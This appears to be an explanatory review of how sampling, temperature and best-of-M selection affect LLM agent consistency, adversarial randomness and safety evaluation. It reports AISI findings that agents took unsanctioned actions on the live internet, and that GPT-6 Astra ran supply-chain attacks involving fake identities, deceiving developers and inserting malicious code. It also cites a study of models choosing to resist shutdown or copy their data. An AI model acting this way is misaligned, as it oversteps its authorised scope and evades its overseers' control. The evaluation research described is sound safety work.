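In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much tool-using agents vary between runs at temperature 1. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. One task was to find a customer's email, look up a contact and schedule a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so the differences between runs came from the models and the servers running them.

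Yagubyan compared the runs in pairs. Tool-sequence similarity is calculated by counting the changes needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, dividing by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from one. If one run searches the emails, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact lookup, their similarity is two thirds. Argument consistency compares the details of each call, such as the date or the recipient, and is the number of matching details divided by the number of distinct details across both calls.

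| Model | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Different tool sequences in ten runs (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

On average, tool-sequence similarity was 0.87 and argument consistency was 0.69. The 0.69 reflects closer agreement than it seems to, because a single difference lowers the score a lot. If two calls have four details each and differ only in the meeting title, they share three of five distinct details and score 0.6. The agents' closing messages were word-for-word identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons, so an automated test that expects exact wording would nearly always fail.

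Vague instructions made the agents less consistent. Argument consistency was 0.52 for requests such as "Get me ready for the investor call" and 0.72 for the more specific tasks. Yagubyan concludes that clearer instructions improve consistency more than changing the model does. This is plausible for the arguments, where the models didn't differ significantly, but Llama's tool sequences varied much more than the other models'.

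Agents that behaved more consistently also tended to succeed more often. When a model's tool-sequence similarity on a task was at least 0.90, it succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 61% when similarity was lower. Part of this link comes from Yagubyan's definition of success, which required the agent to call certain tools. If an agent leaves out a required tool in some runs, its similarity score falls and those runs fail.

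Argument consistency showed no clear relation to success, and Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign. That may be true of searching for "alice" instead of "Alice", but assuming it for other tools would be risky. Two runs that both call "delete", one on old logs and the other on the customer database, have a tool-sequence similarity of 1.

Yagubyan suggests comparing the first two tool calls of each run with a reference, because 60% of the first differences appeared there. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so the first two calls make up most of a typical run, and the result may not hold for agents that take hundreds of steps. The study has no runs at temperature 0, so it can't show how much of the variation comes from sampling. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

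### Opponents who learn the agent's habits

Variation between runs is a nuisance for an operator, but it can protect an agent that has an opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every round to anyone who has noticed. A greedy agent without memory also repeats one move, because it sees the same situation each round.

Let r, p and s be the probabilities with which the agent plays rock, paper and scissors, and let a win count 1 and a loss −1. The opponent's average gain per round is then

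r − s by playing paper

p − r by playing scissors

s − p by playing rock

These three numbers add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is above zero and the opponent can profit by choosing that move. The player can prevent this only by making all three zero, which requires r = p = s = 1/3. This uniform mixed strategy breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who knows it exactly. It also only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, whom an observant player would beat every time.

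The selection rule can undo a good mixed strategy or make a poor one worse. If the policy gives rock 46%, paper 30% and scissors 24%, the opponent can gain 0.22 per round by always playing paper. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the gain to 0.43, and greedy selection raises it to 1. Top-2 truncation would make even the uniform strategy exploitable. If it removed scissors, the agent would play rock and paper half the time each, and the opponent would gain 0.5 per round with paper. For the same reason, DeepNash limits how many moves it cuts.

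### Patrols and unequal targets

Security patrols face a similar problem, since a guard who walks the same route at the same time every night tells burglars when to come. Suppose an agent can inspect one of four servers at a time and an attacker picks one to attack. The attack fails if the agent is inspecting that server and succeeds otherwise. If p_i is the probability that the agent inspects server i, an attacker who knows the probabilities chooses the least inspected server and succeeds with probability

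1 − min_i p_i

When one inspector guards four servers, an attacker who has watched the patrol succeeds least often if each server has a 25% chance of inspection. The attacker still succeeds 75% of the time, because the inspector can check only one server at a time, but watching the patrol first gives no advantage.

Uniform randomness is best here only because the servers are equally valuable. Suppose a successful attack on server A is worth 10 to the attacker and one on B, C or D is worth 5. The best patrol makes all four equally attractive, which means inspecting A with probability 4/7 and each of the others with probability 1/7. The attacker then gains about 4.3 on average from any of them. Other ways of choosing do worse:

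| Patrol | Chance of inspecting A | Chance for each of B, C and D | Attacker's best average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best mix, full sampling (T = 1) | 57% | 14% | 4.3 |
| Same policy at T = 0.5 | 84% | 5% | 4.7 |
| Greedy, always A | 100% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Same policy at T = 2 | 40% | 20% | 6.0 |
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 7.5 |

The uniform patrol does worst because it leaves the valuable server too exposed, while the greedy patrol at least protects that server completely. So an agent that needs a mixed strategy has to draw its actions with the right probabilities, and adding randomness by raising the temperature can do more harm than removing randomness.

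Operators often don't know what an intruder is after, and so can't calculate the best mix. In 2006, Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues proposed algorithms that make an agent's policy more random while keeping its average reward at a required level. If randomness is measured by entropy, the most random policy for a single choice that meets the requirement is a softmax over the rewards. For example, if four patrol routes have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for how much ground they cover, always taking the first gives a reward of 3 but is easy to foresee, while choosing uniformly gives an average of 1.5. If the required average is about 2.5, the most random policy is a softmax at T = 1, which picks the routes with probabilities of about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%.

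### Language models as patrols

A language model can choose very unevenly even when it is told why its choices should be random. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three of Google's Gemini models to act as a security patrol and pick one of four servers to inspect. They instructed the models to give each server an equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit their choices. Each model made 1,024 separate choices.

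| Patrol | Success rate of the best attack |
|---|---|
| Uniform random choice | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.9% |

These choices are too uneven to be due to chance. In 1,024 uniform draws, each server would come up about 256 times, but Gemini 3 Flash inspected the server it chose least only about 35 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one server in 70% of calls and a second in nearly 30%, leaving the other two almost unguarded. Gu and colleagues calculated the attacker's success from these frequencies. A real attacker would have to observe the patrol first, but a few dozen observations would be enough when the choices are this uneven.

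The fault lies in the probabilities the model assigns, since the software samples from them correctly. Gu and colleagues measured these probabilities directly by asking smaller open-weight models for a random digit without any reasoning. Qwen3-8B assigned 66% to a single digit. Before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the same model assigned each digit between 8% and 14%. When a model reasons first, it may choose during its reasoning, and the final token then merely copies that choice.

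Gu and colleagues tried a range of temperatures and truncation settings with Qwen3 models, but none produced the requested distribution. At very high temperatures, the models often failed to answer in the required format. The order of the options also affected which ones were favoured. A model asked to choose uniformly from left, right, up, down and fire favoured "up", but it favoured "left" and "right" when the list began with up and down.

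Showing a model all its earlier choices made its overall frequencies fairly even, but the model then tended to avoid repeating itself, which an attacker can exploit. In the extreme case, a patrol covering four servers could inspect each one exactly 25% of the time but never the same one twice in a row, so an attack on the server it has just left would always succeed. The tendency in the experiment was much weaker. Asking for 1,024 choices in one answer sometimes produced a sequence that repeated every ten numbers.

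Models could make the choice by writing a short program, but this worked only when the random-number generator was properly seeded. The programs used a standard random-number function, yet separate runs kept producing the same result, possibly because the environment running the code reset the seed each time. Telling the models to seed the generator from the clock helped, although Gemini 2.5 didn't always do it, and runs that started almost simultaneously could still favour certain numbers. A clock-based seed also has the weakness against attackers described earlier.

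Models choose at random much better when they are given a random number from outside. Given 0.64 and four servers, a model only has to see that 0.64 falls in the third quarter of the range from 0 to 1 and choose the third server, C. With this method, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test for uniform choice, while the two smaller ones failed. Gu and colleagues suggest giving agents a sampler that keeps its state between calls, so that neither the model nor a fresh copy of the program has to invent a seed.

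For a patrol, the operator can have ordinary software make the random draw instead of the model. The model or a person sets the probabilities for the four servers, and the software draws one using a secret seed, then logs the probabilities, seed and result. The operator can replay every draw from this log, even if the model would produce different text on a second run. An attacker who has watched the patrol for a year still knows only the probabilities for the next draw. This method also works with hosted models that accept no sampling settings.

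## How small chances of an unwanted action add up

Under full sampling, the server agent has a 1% chance of deleting the customer database each time the disk fills up. If the disk fills up 100 times, the agent will probably delete the database at least once. An operator needs to know the risk over the agent's whole period of use, but usually has to estimate it from far fewer decisions than the agent will eventually make.

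### From one decision to thousands

Let p be the chance of an unwanted action at each decision, and suppose that the decisions are independent. A single decision goes well with probability 1 − p, so n decisions in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one unwanted action is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% chance of taking an unwanted action at each decision, it has a 63% chance of taking it at least once in 100 decisions. With a 0.1% chance at each decision, the total reaches 86% over 2,000 decisions, which is why DeepNash discards its least probable moves in long games of Stratego.

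The average number of unwanted actions, n × p, is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The average is one harmful output a day, which a footnote treats as the chance of at least one. That chance is actually 63%, because some days have two or more harmful outputs and 37% have none.

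Temperature changes p, and repetition magnifies the difference. For the server agent, the chances of deleting the database at least once are:

| Temperature | One full disk | 10 full disks | 100 full disks | 1,000 full disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |

To keep the total risk below 1% over 2,000 decisions, the operator needs p below about one in 200,000. At T = 1, that requires F's logit to be about 11.4 below A's, and it is currently only 3.83 below.

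### When decisions are not independent

Some decisions are riskier than others. If decision i has its own chance p_i of going wrong, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this version for a model that answers many different requests. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions with an average risk of 1%. If every decision has a 1% risk, the chance of at least one unwanted action is 63%. If two decisions each have a 50% risk and the other 98 have none, the chance is 75%. If one decision has a 100% risk and the others have none, an unwanted action is certain. The average risk can therefore make a job with a few dangerous steps look safer than it is.

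Differences between deployments have the opposite effect. Suppose half of a company's servers have a 2% risk at every decision and the other half have none. The average risk is still 1%, but only 43% of the servers have at least one unwanted action within 100 decisions. The servers at risk average two unwanted actions each.

One unwanted action can also lead to more. An agent that has deleted a database might delete the logs too, or overwrite the last backup while trying to repair the damage. Suppose the risk is 1% per decision until something goes wrong and 20% afterwards. The chance of at least one unwanted action in 100 decisions is still 63%, because the higher risk applies only after the first one. But the average number of unwanted actions rises from one to about eight.

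The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, which would have affected about 18 runs instead of 10 if they had occurred independently and at random across the runs. Differences between models probably account for some of this clustering, since 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, an evaluator who treated the 19 actions as independent failures would overestimate how many runs go wrong and underestimate how many unsanctioned actions occur in each of those runs.

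### Failures that every copy shares

Every copy of a greedy agent fails in the same situations, while a sampling agent's failures are scattered across situations and copies. The two can cause the same average harm but very different amounts of harm on their worst days.

For example, suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, which all face the same new situation each day, such as a software update that fills their disks. Under greedy selection, the agent deletes its database in 1% of situations and acts safely in the rest. Under full sampling, each copy has an independent 1% chance of deleting its database in every situation.

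| | Greedy selection | Full sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of databases lost per day | 100 | 100 |
| Typical day | None lost | Between 70 and 130 lost |
| Chance of losing at least one on a given day | 1% | Almost 100% |
| Chance of losing more than 200 on a given day | 1% | Almost zero |
| Chance of losing all 10,000 on a given day | 1% | Almost zero |

Whether greedy selection or sampling is better depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. If the company's technicians can restore 200 databases a day, they can keep up with the sampling agents, but about once every 100 days the greedy agents will leave them with 10,000 to restore. If a single failure does all the damage, for instance by publishing a password that every copy uses, greedy selection is much safer, because the sampling agents would almost certainly publish the password on the first day.

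Failures are also easier to find and reproduce with greedy choice. Apart from rounding differences, a single test of the right situation reveals the failure, but an engineer has to think of testing that situation. With sampling, a failure that has a 1% chance in every situation can occur in any test, but 100 test runs still have a 37% chance of missing it.

The contrast is weaker in practice because copies rarely all face the same situation at once. If the 10,000 greedy agents face unrelated situations, their failures will also fall on different days. Sampling agents can also fail together. If the policy gives a harmful action a 60% probability in a situation they all share, about 6,000 copies will take it. If every copy starts with the same random seed, they may all draw the same action.

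The average harm also usually differs between the two rules. Greedy selection causes less harm when all the harmful actions are in the tail, but it can cause more when several safe actions split the probability.

### Temperature and refusals

Most measurements of how selection rules affect safety come from a simpler setting than an agent's, in which a researcher sends a language model the same harmful request many times and records whether it refuses each time.

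In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 such requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A request "flips" at a given temperature if its five responses don't all have the same label.

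The table gives the percentage of requests that flipped at each temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Larsen suggests rounding differences on the graphics processor as a likely cause of the flips at T = 0. Llama gave five identical responses to 73% of requests at T = 0, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. The labelling model also sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. This explains at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0, and possibly more, because Larsen could detect it only when all five responses matched exactly.

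A flip can be a change from a refusal to a partial answer, which may be little more than a refusal with some general advice, so not every flip involves a harmful answer. Over all 20 responses to each request, 24.9% of requests flipped at least once, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. The most unstable requests were mostly for copyrighted text, where it is less clear that the model should refuse, while requests about self-harm were the most stable.

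The rate of full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen warns that this may be because the models wrote less coherent answers at that temperature. So the study shows that a higher temperature makes refusals less consistent, but not that it makes harmful answers more common.

Larsen also checked how well a single response from Llama 3.1 8B represents the model's usual behaviour. One response had the same label as the majority of the five in 98.7% of cases at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. These figures are somewhat inflated because the single response is one of the five that determine the majority. They also don't measure the risk of harm. If a model refuses four times and complies once, a single response agrees with the majority 80% of the time, but the majority label of "refusal" leaves out the 20% chance of compliance.

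In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Keita Broadwater (2026) first tested a small model, Gemma 3N, by repeatedly sending it the same safety-related requests. Its responses failed 5.5% of the time at T = 0, 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports the same three rates from what appears to be the same experiment, so it isn't an independent replication.

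In the longer paper's comparison of four models, failure rates didn't generally rise with temperature. Between T = 0 and T = 0.8, the rate stayed roughly level for three of the models and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS 20B. A "failure" in this study is any response that the labelling model doesn't classify as safe and coherent, so it includes gibberish. At T = 0, gibberish accounted for 6.1 percentage points of GPT-OSS 20B's 7.8% failure rate. The rate may have fallen because the model got stuck in repetitive text less often at higher temperatures, which would make its output more coherent but no less harmful.

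The definition of failure also changes the comparison between models. When only harmful responses count as failures, Broadwater estimates 5,361 failures per 100,000 requests for Gemma and 1,262 for GPT-OSS, a ratio of about 4 to 1. If answers that should have been refusals also count, the ratio is over 11 to 1. If gibberish counts as well, the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1. These rates are for requests chosen to test safety, so a model answering ordinary requests would fail much less often.

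Failures occurred at every temperature Broadwater tried, but they were unevenly distributed. In the shorter paper's test with three responses per request, 82% of model-request pairs had no failures, while some failed all three times. An average failure rate therefore combines requests that the model nearly always handles well with a few that it reliably gets wrong.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

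Angell and colleagues looked for much rarer failures. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around the models' safety training. They compared one greedy answer to each request with 10,000 sampled answers at T = 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
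| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Much of the gap comes from the number of attempts. If a request has a one-in-5,000 chance of a harmful answer, a user who asks once will almost never see one, but 10,000 attempts have an 86% chance of producing at least one. The table therefore shows that one greedy answer reveals little about what a heavily used model will eventually write under sampling, even though it doesn't establish that a single sampled answer is much more dangerous than a greedy one.

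Errors by the labelling model add up in the same way. If it wrongly marks one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests will have at least one false alarm after 10,000 answers each. An evaluator who relies on this kind of count should have people check the flagged answers, particularly when a request has only one or two.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent n times in the same conditions and sees no unwanted action. The true rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

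(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an unwanted action never occurs in n test runs, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, where 3 is the rounded natural logarithm of 20. A hundred clean runs therefore rule out rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000. This limit assumes that the runs are independent and that the test situations resemble those in deployment. A greedy agent mostly produces the same result when it is rerun on the same input, so the evaluator has to vary the situations.

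A clean test has to be much longer than the deployment to show that an unwanted action is unlikely. For example, an operator might want at most a 10% chance of an unwanted action over 2,000 decisions. This requires p to be below about one in 19,000. Establishing that takes about 57,000 clean test decisions, or 28 times as many as the agent will make in deployment.

If some runs fail, the evaluator can report a failure rate per run. AISI did this in September 2026 when it tested whether OpenAI's models would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

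The article doesn't give the number of runs, so we can't tell how precise these rates are. The percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, for example. In that case, Astra's true rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 43%, and GPT-5.5's could be as high as 6% despite no recorded attacks.

A single unlucky draw probably doesn't explain Astra's attacks. If an attack were one random action in a run of 100 independent decisions, a chance of about 0.35% per decision would produce the 29.2%. But the attacks involved many steps towards the same end, such as creating fake identities, deceiving developers and adding malicious code to software. An agent is very unlikely to produce such a sequence by picking improbable actions independently. More likely, something early in the run led the model to a plan that made the later steps quite probable. If so, removing improbable actions at each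 step might do little to prevent the attacks.

The rate applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI ran the models in a simulation and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. It warns that the models may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently. Astra often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some attacks. However, Help Net Security reports that complete attacks still occurred occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope.

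Evaluators can get by with fewer repeated runs if they concentrate them where the results are still uncertain. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps testing those cases and stops when an estimate is precise or stable enough. A statistical method from Angell and colleagues matched estimates from 10,000 samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

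Testing a few hundred requests repeatedly can't directly show what will happen over 100,000 different ones, because the test may not include the riskiest requests. Jones and colleagues try to forecast how risky those will be.

Jones and colleagues first estimate the probability that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than recording one answer per request, because two requests that both led to a refusal may have had very different chances of producing the behaviour, such as 1% and 0.001%. They then take the ten highest probabilities and convert each into a score, −ln(−ln p). A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, among the riskiest requests, this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten points and extend it.

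For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of requests in a test have a probability of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% have a probability of at least 1%. The value of −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third again with each further factor of ten, the forecasts are:

| Number of requests | Forecast for the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
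| 100,000 | 13% |

In this example, a developer who tested 1,000 requests would have found none with much more than a 1% chance of triggering an unwanted action, but should expect 100,000 requests to include one with a chance of roughly 13%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 requests to predict the highest risk among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some of the rest missed by much more. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they can lead a developer to release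 an unsafe model.

A second test is closer to an agent's choice of action. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked the model to choose between two actions, one of which would increase its power, prevent its shutdown or copy its data elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of the unwanted choice, and were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases where no test instructions had pushed that probability above 50%. These cases matter most because a greedy agent with two options chooses the unwanted one every time once its probability exceeds 50%.

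The method depends on the test requests coming from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour, as an attacker adapting to the model would. The line is also based on only ten points, so a few unusual requests can shift the forecast. An answer to a two-option question may also not match what the model would do as an agent with real tools.

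### Searching the paths a run could take

The choices an agent could make during a run form a tree. Each branch is something the model might write, and after a tool call the tree continues from whatever the tool returned. Sampling follows one path at a time and often repeats the most probable ones. Suppose an unsafe path needs two unlikely choices, each with a probability of 10%. The path then has a probability of 1%, so there is a 37% chance that 100 sampled runs will all miss it. A search of the tree can examine both choices directly and multiply their probabilities.

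*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a search of this kind, called BOA. The user specifies the model, the task, the tools, and the temperature and truncation settings the agent will have in deployment. BOA extends the model's text four tokens at a time, carries out any tool calls in a test environment, and has another model judge whether the result is safe. It first tries a range of early branches, then concentrates on those that seem most likely to lead to an unsafe result.

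The tree is far too large to search completely, so Lin and colleagues have BOA drop paths that are too improbable compared with typical paths of the same length. A fixed cutoff would not work, because even a typical path becomes extremely improbable as it gets longer. If a typical 20-token path has a probability of one in 10,000 and the user sets the limit at 1% of that, BOA keeps paths with a probability of at least one in a million.

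The resulting safety score is the share of the remaining paths' total probability that belongs to safe paths. If the remaining safe paths have a total probability of 0.6 and the unsafe ones 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Lin and colleagues ran BOA on 72 tasks with four models, giving each task up to ten minutes. BOA found unsafe paths in tasks where the greedy run had been safe. On the tasks all four models had passed greedily, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.88. An evaluator using greedy choice would have recorded no failures for that model on these tasks, although the deployed agent would sample its tokens. Over all the tasks, the best average was 0.53, but Lin and colleagues had deliberately included many tasks that at least one model failed.

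These scores may not accurately estimate the deployed agent's failure rate. In describing the experiments, the paper calls the score the fraction of explored paths that are safe, which isn't the same as their share of the probability. Because BOA looks for unsafe paths, a simple count would make the agent seem more dangerous than it is. Counting tool calls with invalid syntax as safe makes it seem less dangerous. The unsafe paths BOA finds are probably more useful than the score, since an engineer can inspect them to see where the agent went wrong.

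Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out failures in a large deployment, because the paths BOA drops can still occur. If those paths have a total probability of 0.1% per run, and unsafe ones account for a tenth of that, 10,000 runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one unsafe result. The search also needs the model's token probabilities, which some hosted models don't provide.

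## Choosing among sampled candidates with a second score

An agent can draw several actions from its policy, score each with a separate program, and execute only the one with the highest score. This can find a good action to which the policy gives a low probability. But if the scores are wrong, this method can make a harmful action more likely than plain sampling would.

### How best-of-M works

In best-of-M, which many papers call best-of-N, the agent draws M candidate actions independently from the policy, and a critic scores each one. The critic can be a network trained to predict the reward that will follow an action, or a general language model that compares the candidates. The agent then executes the candidate with the highest score.

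Suppose the server agent has a critic that scores each command at its true value, from 10 for A down to −500 for F. With three candidates, the agent executes A if at least one of them is A, which happens 84% of the time (1 − 0.54³). It deletes the database only if all three candidates are F, which has a one-in-a-million chance. The average value of the executed command is 9.8, compared with 3.8 under full sampling.

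Greedy selection does slightly better here, at 10, because the most probable command is also the best. Best-of-M has the advantage when a less probable command is best. If C, asking for more storage, were worth 14, greedy selection would never choose it, but best-of-8 would choose it 73% of the time.

Drawing candidates also limits how far a critic can change the agent's behaviour, because the agent can't execute an action that isn't among them. If the policy gives an action probability p, the chance that at least one of the M candidates is that action is

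1 − (1 − p)^M ≤ M × p

The inequality holds because each of the M candidates has probability p of being that action, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Best-of-M therefore raises an action's probability at most M-fold, however the critic scores the candidates. With eight candidates, the server agent deletes the database in at most 7.7% of cases, even if an attacker controls the critic.

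Here p is the probability under the sampling settings that produced the candidates, so a higher temperature weakens the limit. At T = 2, the policy gives F a probability of almost 5%, and the limit for eight candidates rises to about 32%.

### Choosing each command of a coding agent

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by running commands in a terminal. At every turn, one language model wrote four or eight candidate actions. A second, more capable model read the whole list and picked the one it judged most likely to make progress. The agent ran only that action, so it didn't need the separate copies of the computer that choosing among complete attempts would require. An agent working on somebody's own laptop doesn't have such copies.

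The results for four and eight candidates combine runs with two different selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Model writing the commands | Candidates per turn | Attempts that solved the task | Average turns | Tokens written, relative to one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6 to 3.9 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 76.7% | 34 to 37 | 5.6 to 6.3 |
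| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8% | 40 | 5.2 to 5.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2 to 8.7 |

Bhandari and colleagues compared each selector's pick with a random pick from the same list. The selectors picked empty or malformed tool calls less often than random choice did in every setting. They also generally picked repeats of a failed command less often, although this difference wasn't statistically significant for K2-Horizon.

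In a separate analysis of 36 harder tasks, a language model checked complete runs for 28 kinds of bad behaviour. It found looping in 24% of K2-Horizon's ordinary runs and in 8% to 10% of its runs with a selector. For Qwen3.6, looping fell from 42% to between 24% and 26%. The K2-Horizon figures probably exaggerate the improvement, because the 36 tasks were ones that its ordinary runs had failed at least once. But Qwen3.6's results weren't used to choose the tasks, and its looping fell by about as many percentage points. The judging model was a version of one of the selectors, so it may have favoured the kind of command it would pick itself.

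The selectors were told to look for progress, not safety. They picked fewer commands that only read files and more that edited them, and they favoured actions that chain several commands. These choices help explain why the runs were shorter, but chained commands also give a person who approves each action more to check at once. The share of runs with risky actions rose from 3% to 4% for K2-Horizon and fell from 10% to 3% for Qwen3.6, but neither change was statistically significant.

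It is also unclear how much of the gain came from having several commands to choose from and how much from the selectors' greater ability. In public results, Kimi-K3 working alone scores about 88% on these tasks, though with different agent software. In K2-Horizon's runs, Kimi-K3 wrote nearly as many tokens choosing commands as K2-Horizon writes when it does a task by itself. An operator willing to use Kimi-K3 that much might give it the whole task instead. The study didn't test a selector weaker than the model writing the commands.

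Bhandari and colleagues also prove that best-of-M earns at least as much reward on average as the ordinary policy if the selected actions' average advantage isn't negative in the situations the best-of-M agent encounters. An action's advantage is the reward the agent can expect after taking that action minus the reward it can expect after an ordinary draw from its policy, assuming in both cases that the ordinary policy makes all the later choices. The condition allows the critic to make mistakes, as long as its good picks make up for them.

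### Early and late checkpoints of a robot policy

The benefit of a critic can disappear as the policy improves. In *RLDX-1 Technical Report*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to twist a light bulb in its socket until it lights up. They improved the policy in three rounds of reinforcement learning, then added best-of-8 to the policy from each round. Each candidate was a short sequence of motor commands, and the critic predicted how well it would turn out.

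The policy makes each candidate by gradually turning random noise into motor commands. To get more varied candidates, Kim and colleagues multiplied this noise by a "temperature" of 1.5. After the first round of training, best-of-8 reduced the average number of twisting attempts from 8.5 to 4.9. It increased the average by 2.3 attempts after the second round and 2.2 after the third. The third-round policy needed only 4.1 attempts without best-of-8, so the increase was about 50%. With 32 candidates, the first-round policy needed 5.7 attempts, more than with 8.

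Kim and colleagues conclude that the method works as exploration. It helps a policy that still misses good movements, but it pushes a nearly finished one away from movements already close to the best. This is plausible, but another possible explanation is that the critic judged the later policies' movements less accurately because it relied on features from the first-round policy's network. The experiment also changed the noise and the selection together. Running the third-round policy with the extra noise but no critic would show how much of the damage came from the noise.

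Before these trials, Kim and colleagues had examined the third-round policy's candidates on recorded data. The critic's top-scoring candidate scored clearly higher than the average candidate only at temperatures above 2. They considered such temperatures unsafe on the real robot because it occasionally made movements unlike any in its training. At 1.5, the robot's actions were therefore noisier, but the top candidate scored little higher than the average one.

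### How varied the candidates should be

Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of temperature more systematically in *Learning from Trials and Errors*. Their simulated robot arm has to fit objects into the compartments of a cupboard. A language model proposes several placements, and a second model writes a short assessment of each and scores it from 0 to 100. The agent carries out the highest-scoring placement. It later reviews the results and retrains both models during the task.

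| Temperature | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% |
| 1.25 | 60.0% |
| 1.5 | 59.8% |
| 1.75 | 49.5% |
| 2 | 47.0% |

At T = 0 all the candidates are the same, so the scores make no difference. At T = 1.75 the agent does worse than at T = 0, probably because too many of its candidates are poor. A middle value also worked best for the number of candidates. Success rose from 53.0% with one candidate to 60.0% with six, then fell slightly to 58.8% with ten. These temperatures apply to tokens, so they aren't comparable with the robot's noise setting of 1.5.

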